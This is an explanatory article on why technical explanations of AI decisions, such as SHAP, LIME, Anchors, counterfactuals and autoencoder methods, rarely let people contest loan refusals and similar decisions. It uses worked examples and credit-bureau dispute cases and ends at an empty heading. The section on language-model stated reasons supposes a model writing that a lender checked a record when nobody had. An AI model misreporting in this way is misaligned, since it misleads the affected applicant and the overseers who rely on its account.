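# The limits of technical explanations for AI decisions, and what else people need to contest them

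## AI decisions, explanations and what contesting a decision takes

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about individual people, or to prepare decisions that an official then issues. In most of these systems, a model, which is a formula fitted to records of past cases, turns facts about a person into a number, and the organisation acts on that number. Some models are tables of points simple enough to add up by hand, while others are neural networks with too many adjustable values for anyone to follow by reading them. Researchers in explainable AI write software to explain the output of such models, for instance by listing the facts that most affected it. Part of their aim has long been to give people some control over decisions that go against them, in the hope that someone who learns why a bank refused them a loan can challenge the refusal.

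Contesting a decision here means challenging it as wrong after it has been made and seeking its review or reversal. The affected person is the one whose loan, job or benefit is at stake, and the decision-maker is the organisation that uses the AI system and is responsible for the result. An accurate account of how the AI system computed its result may give the affected person no grounds for complaint, and even if it gives her excellent grounds, there may be nobody to hear her complaint.

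### From a person's records to a refusal

A bank deciding on a loan application wants to know whether the applicant will repay. Nobody can observe this in advance, so the bank uses features, which are recorded facts, such as salary or past defaults, that tend to go with repaying or not repaying. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the steps that follow in terms general enough to cover both lending and the detection of cheating in exams.

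The bank first collects records about the applicant. She supplies some of them, such as her age and the sum she wants. Others come from the bank's own files, and the rest from outside sources, including public registers and court judgments. Any of these records can be wrong. She may have changed jobs since she filled in the form, her credit history may list one debt twice, or the court judgment may concern a stranger with the same name. She will rarely notice, because she normally knows only the facts she entered herself. In a US Federal Trade Commission study, now more than a decade old, one consumer in five had a verified error in a credit report and one in 20 had a serious one, according to an issue brief from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group (NCLC, 2026).

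The model then uses the records to estimate the probability that she will repay. Its builders made some choices deliberately, such as the type of model, and others arbitrarily, such as the random number that starts the training. Different choices could have produced a model that is just as accurate overall but approves her. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. An estimate can therefore be badly off for one applicant even when the model performs well on average, and her refusal may depend on an arbitrary choice.

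The bank turns the probability into a decision by comparing it with a cut-off, τ. It approves the loan if p̂(x̃) > τ and refuses it otherwise, where x̃ is the facts as the bank has recorded them and p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability of repayment. The cut-off is a matter of policy. With τ at 0.9, the bank turns away people with an estimated 85% chance of repaying, because it would rather lose their business than fund the defaulters among them. An applicant who objects that this is too strict is disagreeing with how much risk the bank accepts, and correcting her data will not settle that disagreement.

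The last party involved is whoever issues the decision. A bank often buys a score from a credit bureau and weighs it with other information, so the error may be the fault of a company the applicant never dealt with. If an employee has the final say, they may misuse a sound recommendation or make up for a faulty one, as Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. The applicant then has to understand both what the model produced and what the employee did with it. Huang and Grote analyse only fully automated decisions, which is a real restriction because, as they acknowledge, many fields formally require a human in the process.

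### Models people can read, and explanations added afterwards

Some models need no explanation software. The German credit bureau SCHUFA calculates its new score by adding up points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. According to the law firm PwC Legal, a consumer with no recorded payment disruption, such as a default or a collection case, gets 264 points on that criterion, and one who has only just resolved a disruption gets 100. Anyone with the table of points can therefore work out that the record lowers the second consumer's score by 164 points, even though the disruption has been resolved.

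When a model is too large to read, explaining its decisions takes a further procedure. A local explanation describes how the model behaves at or near one person's case. It may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it moved the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision ("with $5,000 more in income, the bank would have approved"). A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, and people read its terms as the explanation. Many surrogates imitate the model only around a single case, so they are local explanations too. Reconstruction-based explanations come from a simplified encoding that engineers have trained to rebuild a model's inputs or internal signals. Stated reasons are those a language model writes for its own output.

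All of these raise the question of faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the model computed. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues against the whole approach mainly on these grounds. On Leonelli's account, a decision is contestable when the affected party can examine the reasoning that produced it, find a specific point of disagreement and challenge it. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, instead give them an approximation built afterwards, so any challenge to the explanation is a challenge to the approximation. Leonelli would have organisations write down the structure of the reasoning before the system decides anything, so that people can inspect what actually produced the result. The argument is strongest against surrogates. It is weaker against counterfactual explanations, because anyone with access to the model can test them directly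 by running the altered inputs and seeing whether the decision changes.

A readable model is not enough to let the person it scores contest a decision. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explanation helps a person understand a decision, but that contesting it also requires a way to act on that understanding. A transparent model makes it possible to build ways to challenge a decision into the system, but somebody still has to build them. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, describes what can happen when nobody does. One consumer found that the age of his address was recorded wrongly. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he produced a registration certificate, which he would have to pay for, and did not tell him where the data came from. Another consumer asked for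 a review and was told that the score was correct and could not be changed. The federation picked these cases from advice sessions between March and May 2026 because they were striking, so they show that a person can have the points table and still lack an effective way to challenge the score, but not how often this happens.

Only part of the market uses the readable score, too. SCHUFA says about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched to the new one, and it expects about half to have switched by the end of 2026. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) relays findings by two German news organisations that SCHUFA also sells a separate mortgage score, which lenders request about 300 times a week, and supplies some large customers with data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA responds that it never promised a single score.

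### Three purposes of an explanation

People want explanations for different reasons, and what satisfies one request can be useless for another. Huang and Grote separate three purposes.

The bank needs to justify using this system at all. Justification means showing that the system's decisions are acceptable under the rules and norms that govern them, which is different from explaining how the system computed them. Huang and Grote treat justification as a matter of the whole model and everyone it affects. The evidence consists of test results, audits, checks for bias and monitoring after launch. Few applicants could assess this evidence themselves, and they should not have to, because developers and decision-makers are responsible for showing that the model is reliable.

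Recourse concerns what an applicant can change about her own circumstances to get a better decision next time, and it takes the first decision as correct. She is contesting only when she asks whether a decision already made was wrong. In Huang and Grote's account, she has to find the error herself.

Recourse and contestation call for different explanations. Telling a rejected job applicant "With one more internship, you would have reached the interview" helps her plan, but gives her no reason to think the rejection was mistaken. If she is told "Had you been white, you would have reached the interview", she has a strong reason to complain but nothing she can change. Both statements can be true of the same model and the same person. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual explanation will not serve both purposes, because recourse needs facts that people can alter, while the facts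 that matter most in a discrimination complaint are usually ones they cannot. Recourse also assumes that the applicant and the firm are cooperating, whereas their interests conflict when she contests the decision. A firm that chooses which explanation to send therefore has an obvious motive to send the one about internships.

### Wrong on the evidence and wrong in fact

If the applicant thinks the refusal is wrong, she might mean either of two things that Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish. The refusal is wrong on the evidence ("epistemically incorrect") if it differs from the decision that the true values of her recorded features would warrant under the bank's own cut-off. In the notation above, the standard is whether p(x) > τ, where x holds those true values and p is the true probability of repayment for people who share them. The bank instead checked whether p̂(x̃) > τ. The refusal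 is wrong in fact ("normatively incorrect") if she would have repaid.

Suppose the bank's cut-off is a 0.9 probability of repayment. One applicant's file contains a stranger's default, so the model puts her chance of repaying at 0.7, when the true figure for someone with her real record is 0.95. Her refusal is wrong on the evidence, even if she would have lost her job a month later and defaulted, in which case the bank was right in fact by luck. Another hundred applicants have accurate files and a true repayment probability of 0.85. The bank follows its policy and refuses them all, although about 85 would have repaid. Those 85 refusals are right on the evidence but wrong in fact, and inspecting the data or the model will not reveal a mistake in any of them.

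Most applicants care whether the decision was wrong in fact, which is much the harder of the two kinds of error to prove. The bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because she never had the loan. By contrast, a student accused of cheating in an exam either cheated or didn't, and early drafts or a version history may show which. For the loan, the nearest substitute for such proof is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, meaning facts that the model did not take in and that would change the decision if the bank counted them.

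Both senses take the decision-maker's own aims for granted. A refusal can be right on the evidence and in fact but still be unlawful or unfair, for instance because the model relies on a characteristic that predicts default but is illegal for lenders to use. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out such objections. Huang and Grote put discrimination first among the grounds for contesting a decision.

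### Enough to trigger a review, enough to overturn

Huang and Grote set out two standards for how much an applicant must show. Under the triggering standard, her information is enough if it shows a serious possibility of error, in which case the decision-maker should start a review. Under the overturn standard, it must be enough to reverse the original decision. They adopt the triggering standard, and add that what counts as compelling depends on the legal framework or social practice.

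Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage on the grounds that her debts are too high for her income. The bank might have made a clerical error, used a wrong formula or relied on an old record. If it tells her the debt-to-income ratio below which it would have approved her, and she calculates that hers is lower, she has enough to trigger a review. To overturn the refusal, she would also have to prove her true figures and show that the bank's system approves her when run on them. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore allow affected people a limited number of what-if queries, which are requests to run the decision-maker's model on inputs they choose.

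Corrected records of this kind, overruling evidence and predictive multiplicity are the three sorts of evidence that, in their view, can warrant reversal by the decision-maker's own standards. The case for multiplicity is weaker. If ten of a hundred equally good models would have approved the applicant, there is some chance that the refusal was wrong on the evidence, but a modest chance of error looks more like a reason to review a decision than to reverse it.

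Much of the disagreement over whether explanations help people contest decisions comes from writers using different standards. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the usual explanations are insufficient to overturn a decision, because an explanation may reveal that the model errs somewhere near an applicant's case even though its decision in her own case is correct. Huang and Grote allow that the right counterfactual explanation can support a contest, by which they mean that it can trigger a review. The two positions are compatible, and Huang and Grote are pessimistic about whether the right explanation will reach the person who needs it.

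### What a contest needs

An explanation is at most one of the things a person needs to contest an AI decision. She needs notice of the decision, the data used to make it, a ground for challenging it, evidence for that ground, someone with the power to change the result, and a remedy.

The need for notice is easy to overlook. A job applicant who hears nothing may never learn that software filtered her out, and Moreira and colleagues list insufficient notice and unclear routes of appeal among the persistent barriers to contesting a decision. Access to the data is the easiest of the six to provide and often helps more than an explanation would. Huang and Grote observe that in Aisha's case, the bank could show her the record, ask whether it is right and up to date, and run the application again if it is not.

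A person may have a ground for contesting a decision but lack the evidence to support it. Kyle Behm, an American, was rejected for low-skill service jobs, which led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. A counterfactual explanation might have told him that a better test result would have got him an interview. Huang and Grote explain that to build a case on this, he also had to show that his bipolar disorder caused the poor result and that the condition had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point. Another candidate with the same test result and explanation might have had no such reports.

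Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado whose case ProPublica (2026) reported, had everything listed so far. Her former husband's $240,000 student debt appeared on her credit report and lowered her score by about 85 points. She knew about the entry and what was wrong with it, and the loan's account manager had confirmed in writing that she did not owe the money. All three big American credit bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. When she tried again by certified mail, one of them, TransUnion, sent a postcard saying it did not believe the letter came from her. She sued in January 2026.

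She lacked a reviewer who would look at the documents. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to answer disputes covering 38 million entries, or some 220,000 entries each, though the company says it has since added staff. Experian, another of the three bureaus, settled nearly 20% of the complaints that reached it through the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in the consumer's favour in 2024, and under 1% in 2025. The bureaus reply that many complaints are illegitimate and come from firms that charge people to attack accurate records. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) partly supports them, as it also names credit repair firms among the causes of the growth in complaints. It also reports that in about half of the credit-reporting complaints the regulator passed on between January 2024 and June 2025, consumers disputed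 the accuracy of their files or the handling of an earlier dispute, and said they had already tried to have the credit bureau fix the problem.

The remedy has to fit the harm. Huang and Grote count review, correction, reconsideration and a rerun of the procedure as ways of revoking a decision, but some of these help the person much more than others. Sheppard wanted to buy a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father. If a lender has already refused an applicant in her position, the refusal stands even after the credit report is corrected, until the lender runs the application again.

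## How explanations of a single decision are computed

When a lender refuses someone and sends an explanation, the content of that explanation depends heavily on which algorithm the lender picked to produce it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) found more than 100 explanation algorithms in 30 recent surveys, but 91% of them appeared in fewer than ten of the surveys. SHAP, LIME, Anchors and a counterfactual method called DiCE are among those that appeared in ten or more.

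A small example is enough to show how they work. A lender scores its applicants with the formula

score = 20 + income − debts − 15 × missed payments

where money is in thousands of euros, and it approves anyone who reaches 45. One applicant has an income of 40, debts of 10 and one missed payment on file. She scores 20 + 40 − 10 − 15 = 35, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 45, debts of 8 and 0.2 missed payments, and scores 54. Nobody needs explanation software for a formula this short, but the shortness lets a reader check by hand whether each explanation is right.

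### SHAP: dividing up the gap from the average

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a feature attribution method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the three inputs as the players and divides among them the gap between the applicant's score and the average score, which is 35 − 54 = −19 points.

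Imagine that the lender knows nothing about the applicant and so expects her to score 54. It then learns her income, debts and missed payments one at a time, and the expected score moves with each fact. SHAP credits each input with the movement it causes, averaged over every order in which the lender could have learned the facts:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs the lender already knows, and v(S) is the score the lender expects when it knows only those inputs. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty or holds both of the others, and 1/6 when S holds one.

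Learning that she has one missed payment lowers the expected score from 54 to 42 if the lender knows nothing else, from 49 to 37 if it already knows her income, from 52 to 40 if it knows her debts, and from 47 to 35 if it knows both. The drop is 12 points every time, so the attribution for missed payments is −12. The same procedure gives −5 for income and −2 for debts, and the three attributions add up to −19. When a formula only adds and subtracts, multiplying an input's weight by its distance from the average gives the same result, in this case −15 × (1 − 0.2) = −12. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other division of this kind meets three conditions they set, including that the attributions must account for the whole output.

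Averaging over orders matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender changes its formula so that a missed payment subtracts 15 points only when debts exceed 5, and compares the applicant with a single other person who has an income of 45, debts of 4 and no missed payments. That person scores 61. If the applicant's missed payment is added before her debts, it doesn't change the score, because debts are still 4, and adding her debts then lowers the score by 21 points. In the opposite order, her debts lower it by 6 and the missed payment by 15. SHAP averages the two orders and gives −13.5 for debts and −7.5 for the missed payment. If the other person had owed 8 instead of 4, the values would have been −2 for debts and −15 for the missed payment. Changing only the comparison person would therefore double the value given to the missed payment.

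The choice of comparison group can affect attributions even more, with or without an interaction between features. Under the original formula, the lender could compare her only with other people it refused. If they average an income of 35, debts of 12 and one missed payment, their average score is 28, and her attributions become +5 for income, +2 for debts and 0 for the missed payment. These figures correctly explain why she scored better than other refused applicants, but not why the lender refused her. A reader who didn't know which group the lender had used might conclude that the missed payment played no part. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which switching the reference data moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to another, and adds that the criteria for choosing the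 data are unclear in areas such as lending.

Correlated inputs complicate the calculation further. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score of people who share the known values. If applicants with a missed payment owe 12 on average, then learning of the missed payment lowers the expected score to 38 rather than 42, because the lender now also expects higher debts. Part of the reduction attributed to the missed payment therefore comes from debts the applicant may not have. To keep the calculation manageable, software often treats the inputs as unrelated. The figures of −5, −2 and −12 were also calculated this way.

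SHAP uses approximations because the number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input and exceeds a million at 20 inputs. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, runs the model on a sample of these sets and estimates the attributions by weighted regression.

### Searching for the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation doesn't divide up credit at all. The software looks for an altered copy of the applicant whom the lender would approve, and tries to keep the alterations small. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote this as an optimisation. With the lender's numbers, it is to find the x′ that minimises

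λ × (f(x′) − 45)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant as recorded, x′ is the altered copy and f is the scoring formula. The squared term penalises a copy whose score misses the target, and d measures how far the copy is from the applicant. The software solves the problem, raises λ so that missing the target costs more, and solves it again, until the copy's score is close enough.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by that feature's typical spread:

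d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of applicants' values from the median value. Suppose it is 10 for income and 4 for debts. With λ at 0.01, the best copy has an income only 5 higher and scores 40, because going further would add more to the distance than it took off the penalty. With λ at 1, its income is 9.95 higher and it scores 44.95. Raising λ brings the score closer to the target but never exactly to it, so someone has to decide how close is enough. When Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would bring a patient's predicted diabetes risk to 0.5, their software returned ones that brought it to 0.51.

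Several changes would get the applicant approved:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by 10 | 45 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Debts down by 10 | 45 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Income up by 5 and debts down by 5 | 45 | 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75 |
| No missed payment | 50 | depends on the scale |

Taken literally, the squared term would count the score of 50 as a miss, so the lender has to treat any score of 45 or more as on target. The distance for missed payments raises another problem. Missed payments average 0.2 per applicant, so at least four applicants in five have none. The median and the median absolute deviation are therefore both 0, and the formula divides by zero. The lender has to make up a scale instead. If it picks 0.5, removing the missed payment has a distance of 2, and the software reports that the applicant needed 10 more in income. If it picks 2, the distance is 0.5, and the software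 reports that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. The explanation she receives can therefore depend on a scale the lender chose only to avoid dividing by zero.

Other ways of measuring distance give stranger results. With plain squared differences, the nearest copy that scores 45 has €44 more in income, €44 less in debts and about two-thirds of a missed payment fewer. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. The dataset coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1 and rescaled the distance, they got explanations that people can use. For example, one student would have had an average predicted score with an exam result of 34, and another with a result of 33.5 if they had also been white.

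The search starts from random points and can produce different counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set of them. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Freiesleben and colleagues note that most current methods find a close counterfactual rather than the closest one, and that closeness matters less for contesting a decision than for recourse. That seems right, since an applicant who suspects a mistake would want to see every recorded fact that could have changed the result, not only the one that is easiest to alter.

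Each of these explanations holds for one version of the model. Wachter and colleagues point out that because lenders update their models, a lender must either compute the counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model it used.

### The missed payment belongs to someone else

Now suppose the missed payment was another customer's and ended up in the applicant's file because they share a name. Her true score is 20 + 40 − 10 = 50, so the lender should have approved her. In the terms used earlier, the refusal is wrong on the evidence.

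The explanations computed so far still describe the model correctly. The recorded missed payment did pull her score 12 points below the average, and 10 more in income would have got her the loan. But none of these explanations could show her that the record is false, because the software that computes them works from the same file as the model and has nothing to compare it with. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit in their own method. They define a counterfactual as describing only what the system believes, which need not match reality.

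Wachter and colleagues still think a counterfactual explanation can help an applicant whose data contains an error, and they have a point. A lender may hold thousands of records on one person, and an applicant who doesn't know which of them mattered has to check them all. If the lender tells her that it would have approved her without the missed payment, she knows which record to check, and she can tell it is wrong because she never missed a payment. Wachter and colleagues call this a guided audit of the data. They also use it to defend their distance formula, which adds up separate changes, because this is a sensible way to model recording errors that occur independently of each other.

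How much an explanation helps the applicant find the error depends on which one she receives. If SHAP compares her with the average applicant, the missed payment gets the largest value of the three inputs, which is a good hint, but it gets zero if the comparison is with refused applicants. The counterfactual about income would lead her to seek a pay rise. She would spot the error at once if the lender showed her the three inputs.

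### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

SHAP measures an applicant against other people, whereas LIME looks at how the model behaves around her own case. It fits a surrogate, usually a straight-line formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that resemble her, and fits a simple model g to the results by minimising

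Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between a copy z and the applicant x, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple, for example by capping the number of features it uses. The width σ determines how close a copy must be to count as nearby. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ gets 0.02.

A straight line fits the lender's original formula perfectly, so with raw inputs and no cap on features, LIME's fitted slopes are 1, −1 and −15 whatever the width. The width does matter in the version where a missed payment takes off 15 points only when debts exceed 5. If only the applicant's debts vary, while her income stays at 40 and her missed payments at one, her score falls by one point for each extra thousand of debt, plus a single drop of 15 points when debts pass 5. For simplicity, this example gives every copy within a certain range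 the same weight. If the copies' debts are spread evenly from 6 to 14, all of them exceed 5 and the fitted slope is −1. From 4 to 16, a few copies have debts below 5 and the slope becomes −1.57. From 0 to 20, it is about −1.84.

The narrow line is exactly right about small changes, but it would lead the applicant to think she had to clear all 10 debts to gain 10 points, when cutting them to 5 would raise her score to 55. The wide line reflects the drop but puts it in the wrong place. It gives her current score as 38.75 instead of 35, and it predicts approval once her debts fall to about 6.6. At that level, the lender would score her at 38.4 and refuse her again.

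Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model's output curves sharply even close to the case in question, there may be no straight line that describes it faithfully. They suggest estimating how well the line fits and showing people that estimate. This would be of limited help in this example, because the wide line accounts for 86% of the variation in scores between 0 and 20, which sounds reassuring.

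In a more extreme case, Wachter and colleagues fitted lines to a wavy curve at the same point but over different ranges, and the lines sloped in opposite directions. One line predicted a score of −10 at an input where the curve gave 91.5. A counterfactual search avoids this kind of error by running the real model, but it cannot show which way the score generally moves.

There is no agreed way to set the neighbourhood's width. *OptiLIME* (2020) treats it as a trade-off, in which a wider neighbourhood gives results that vary less between runs and a narrower one fits the model better. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) reports that LIME's software for tabular data sets the width to 0.75 without giving a reason. It also shows that a very narrow width can fail. On one example from a wine dataset, a width of 0.1 made every coefficient zero, which in a loan decision would imply that nothing about the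 applicant mattered.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) explains that the standard software first sorts each numerical feature into ranges, so it doesn't report slopes for raw amounts. The applicant would read that having debts between, say, 8 and 12 lowered her score. This is easier to understand, but it hides any drop in the score within a range.

Sovrano and colleagues rate exact SHAP five out of five for including only features that influence the output, and LIME two out of five. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, revised from a first draft by ChatGPT. They compare the methods in general, so they don't settle which one serves a particular applicant better. LIME describes the lender's original formula exactly despite its low rating, and SHAP can still mislead if the comparison group is badly chosen.

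### Anchors: rules that hold the decision fixed

An applicant who receives a LIME explanation cannot tell how far it extends. The inventors of LIME later designed Anchors to fix this, and the result is a rule with clear limits. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of conditions A that the person meets and that almost always comes with the same decision:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets A ) ≥ 0.95

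Here f is the decision (approve or refuse), and z is an altered case in which the software keeps the conditions in A and redraws everything else at random. They used a threshold of 0.95, but a user can set another. Many rules may meet the threshold, in which case the software prefers the one with the greatest coverage, the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions. In an earlier version, *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) looked for the shortest rule instead. One of their anchors was that a model would almost always predict an income of $50,000 or less for anyone not educated beyond high school, regardless of their other features.

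To try this on the lender's original formula, suppose that incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 70 and debts from 0 to 16, that one applicant in five has a missed payment, and that the three are unrelated. Under these assumptions, which match the averages given above, the lender refuses 32% of all applicants. The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everybody, and adds one condition at a time. Three conditions that fit the applicant are an income of at most 40, debts of at least 10 and a missed payment. The lender refuses 72% of people who meet the income condition, 56% of those with a missed payment and 42% of those with debts of at least 10. The search therefore keeps the income condition and tries adding each of the others. Adding the debt condition raises the refusal rate to 92%, and adding the missed payment instead raises it to 100%. The anchor is therefore "income of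 at most 40 and a missed payment", and it covers 8% of applicants.

Nobody can calculate these percentages exactly for a real model, so the software estimates them from samples. It uses most of its samples on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart. The chosen rule is therefore guaranteed to meet the threshold only with high probability.

The applicant would conclude from this anchor that, given the income and the missed payment in her file, no level of debt could have changed the decision. That is very nearly true, because she would have reached 45 only with no debts at all, and such cases are too rare to show up in the percentages. The anchor also helps her find the false record. If the lender had set the threshold at 0.9, however, the rule "income of at most 40 and debts of at least 10" would also have passed, with a precision of 92%. That rule covers 15% of applicants, compared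 with 8% for the anchor, so a search for the widest rule would choose it, and the missed payment would disappear from the explanation. The rule would still be true at its stated precision, but the applicant, with her real record, is one of the exceptions.

Anchors can reveal facts about a model that a decision-maker might prefer to keep quiet. In a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be re-arrested, Ribeiro and colleagues found a rule that predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail. In a lending model, a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less was enough on its own for the model to predict that the loan would go bad, while for somewhat higher scores the loan's size also mattered. The researchers warn that cases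 close to the cut-off may need longer rules, and these are often the cases people have most reason to dispute.

### Autoencoders: flagging what is unusual

Reconstruction-based methods can use an autoencoder, a neural network with two parts. The encoder learns to compress an input into a shorter code, and the decoder learns to rebuild the input from that code. Because the code is short, the network can rebuild an input well only if it follows the patterns in the training data. Banks can use the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, to look for card fraud.

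*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives the example of an autoencoder trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and then tested on 10,001 new images, one of which showed a shoe. The shoe had the largest reconstruction error. This works only because the autoencoder compresses each image before rebuilding it; a network that simply copied its input would rebuild the shoe as accurately as the other images.

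In a numerical version, a cardholder normally pays about €20 per item. Each payment is a pair of numbers, the number of items and the total price in tens of euros, so an ordinary purchase of three items for €60 is (3, 6). An autoencoder could compress this pair into the single number h = (items + 2 × price) / 5 and rebuild the payment as (h, 2h). For this purchase, h is 3 and the rebuilt payment is (3, 6), with no error. If the cardholder then buys one item for €70, the payment is (1, 7). Again h is 3 and the rebuilt payment is (3, 6), so the error is (1 − 3)² + (7 − 6)² = 5, and the bank blocks the card.

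The error shows only that the payment was unusual for this customer. A thief may have made it, or the customer may have been buying a birthday present. If a thief had bought three items for €60, the error would have been zero. *A Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection Framework in Life Insurance Contracts* (2024) describes a search for four anomalies that the researchers had planted, so they knew the correct answers. A bank that blocks a payment doesn't know whether it was fraudulent, at least until it has asked the customer.

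The methods described above can also explain an error score. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) picks out the features with the largest errors and uses SHAP to find which inputs led the network to rebuild them wrongly. For the €70 payment, the feature with the largest error is the number of items, which the network rebuilt as three instead of one. If the customer's average payment is €40 for two items, SHAP explains the rise from two to three as +1.2 from the price and −0.2 from the item count. The network predicted more items because the price was high. This gives the customer more to respond to than being told that her payment looked suspicious, because she can show a receipt for one expensive item.

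Some systems put a separate classifier after the autoencoder to decide whether a payment is fraudulent. *Locally Interpretable One-Class Anomaly Detection for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2021) describes one with separate LIME explanations for the reconstruction error, the classifier and the whole system. Separate explanations help anyone contesting a blocked payment, because they may well dispute only that the payment is unusual, or only that unusual payments like it are fraud.

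### Sparse autoencoders: taking apart a network's signals

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the signals inside another neural network instead of the facts about a person. When a large network processes a loan application, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, and the individual numbers are often hard to interpret. The sparse autoencoder tries to express such a list as the sum of a few parts, taken from a large stock of possible ones. If a is the list of numbers, then

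encoder: h = ReLU(Wₑ a + bₑ)

decoder: â = W_d h + b_d

loss: ‖a − â‖² + β‖h‖₁

Each entry of h is the strength of one part, and each column of W_d is the pattern that part contributes to the rebuilt signal â. ReLU switches parts off by setting negative values to zero. Training adjusts the W and b values to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the sum of the strengths to limit how many parts are active, with β setting the size of the penalty. Unlike the code of an ordinary autoencoder, h is usually much longer than the signal, but nearly all of its entries are zero for any one input.

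Researchers then look at which inputs activate a part and give it a name, such as "late payment". An explanation of a decision would list the active parts and how strongly each was active. The names are the researchers' interpretation, and the parts are not trained to match human ideas.

In a sparse autoencoder, the reconstruction error is the portion of the signal that the list of parts leaves out, and it can matter even when it is small. In fraud detection, by contrast, the bank is looking for large errors. Suppose that the signal for one applicant is (3, 3.6), and that the sparse autoencoder switches on a single part with a strength of 5 and the pattern (0.6, 0.8). The rebuilt signal is (3, 4), and the squared error is 0.16, less than 1% of the squared size of the signal. Suppose also that the network's score is 2 times the first number plus 10 times the second. From the real signal it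 computes 6 + 36 = 42 and refuses the applicant, but from the rebuilt one it would compute 6 + 40 = 46 and approve her. An explanation based on the active part would therefore account for an approval that never happened. The leftover −0.4 in the second number, which no named part represents, caused the refusal.

Engineers can check for this by putting the rebuilt signal into the network and seeing whether the decision changes. The check requires access to the model's internals, which the applicant does not have.

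### Reasons written by a language model

Lenders can also have a language model write the explanation, whether the model made the decision itself or only drafted the letter. Its stated reasons are much easier to read than a list of attributions, but no step in producing them compares them with the calculation that led to the decision. The model writes them as it writes everything else, by producing text that is likely to follow from what came before. SHAP's figure of −12, by contrast, comes from a defined calculation on the scoring formula, so anyone with the formula and the comparison data can reproduce it. The language model's reasons may still be accurate, and a model that writes out its reasoning before it decides may actually rely on what it has written. Experiments are needed to find out whether it did, because the wording alone is not enough to tell.

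Suppose a language model writes to the applicant that the lender refused her because her income is below average and her debts are above average. Both facts are correct, and the letter sounds like something a loan officer would write. But the original formula shows that these facts don't explain the refusal. If she had the average income of 45 and average debts of 8, but still had the missed payment, she would score 20 + 45 − 8 − 15 = 42, and the lender would still refuse her. With her actual income and debts but no missed payment, she would score 50 and be approved. The letter doesn't mention the missed payment, and the applicant can't run this test herself because she doesn't have access to the scoring model.

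Stated reasons have one advantage over the computed explanations, because a language model can draw on any document in the file. Given a note in which the creditor admits to confusing two customers, it could write that the missed payment was not the applicant's. SHAP, LIME, Anchors and counterfactual search cannot show this from the three inputs. But the language model could just as fluently write that the lender had checked the record with the creditor, even if nobody had. Running the scoring model again would not test that claim, so the applicant would have to ask the lender for proof of the check.

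## Mathematical proofs about what an explanation can show

Every explanation of the loan refusal described the lender's formula correctly, but none could show that the missed payment belonged to a stranger. Freiesleben and colleagues ask more generally how much an applicant can prove from an explanation. They assume that the explanation is accurate and that it contradicts a correct rule of thumb about lending. They prove that even under these favorable assumptions, the contradiction shows only that the model makes a mistake about the applicant or someone similar to her.

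### Four kinds of error

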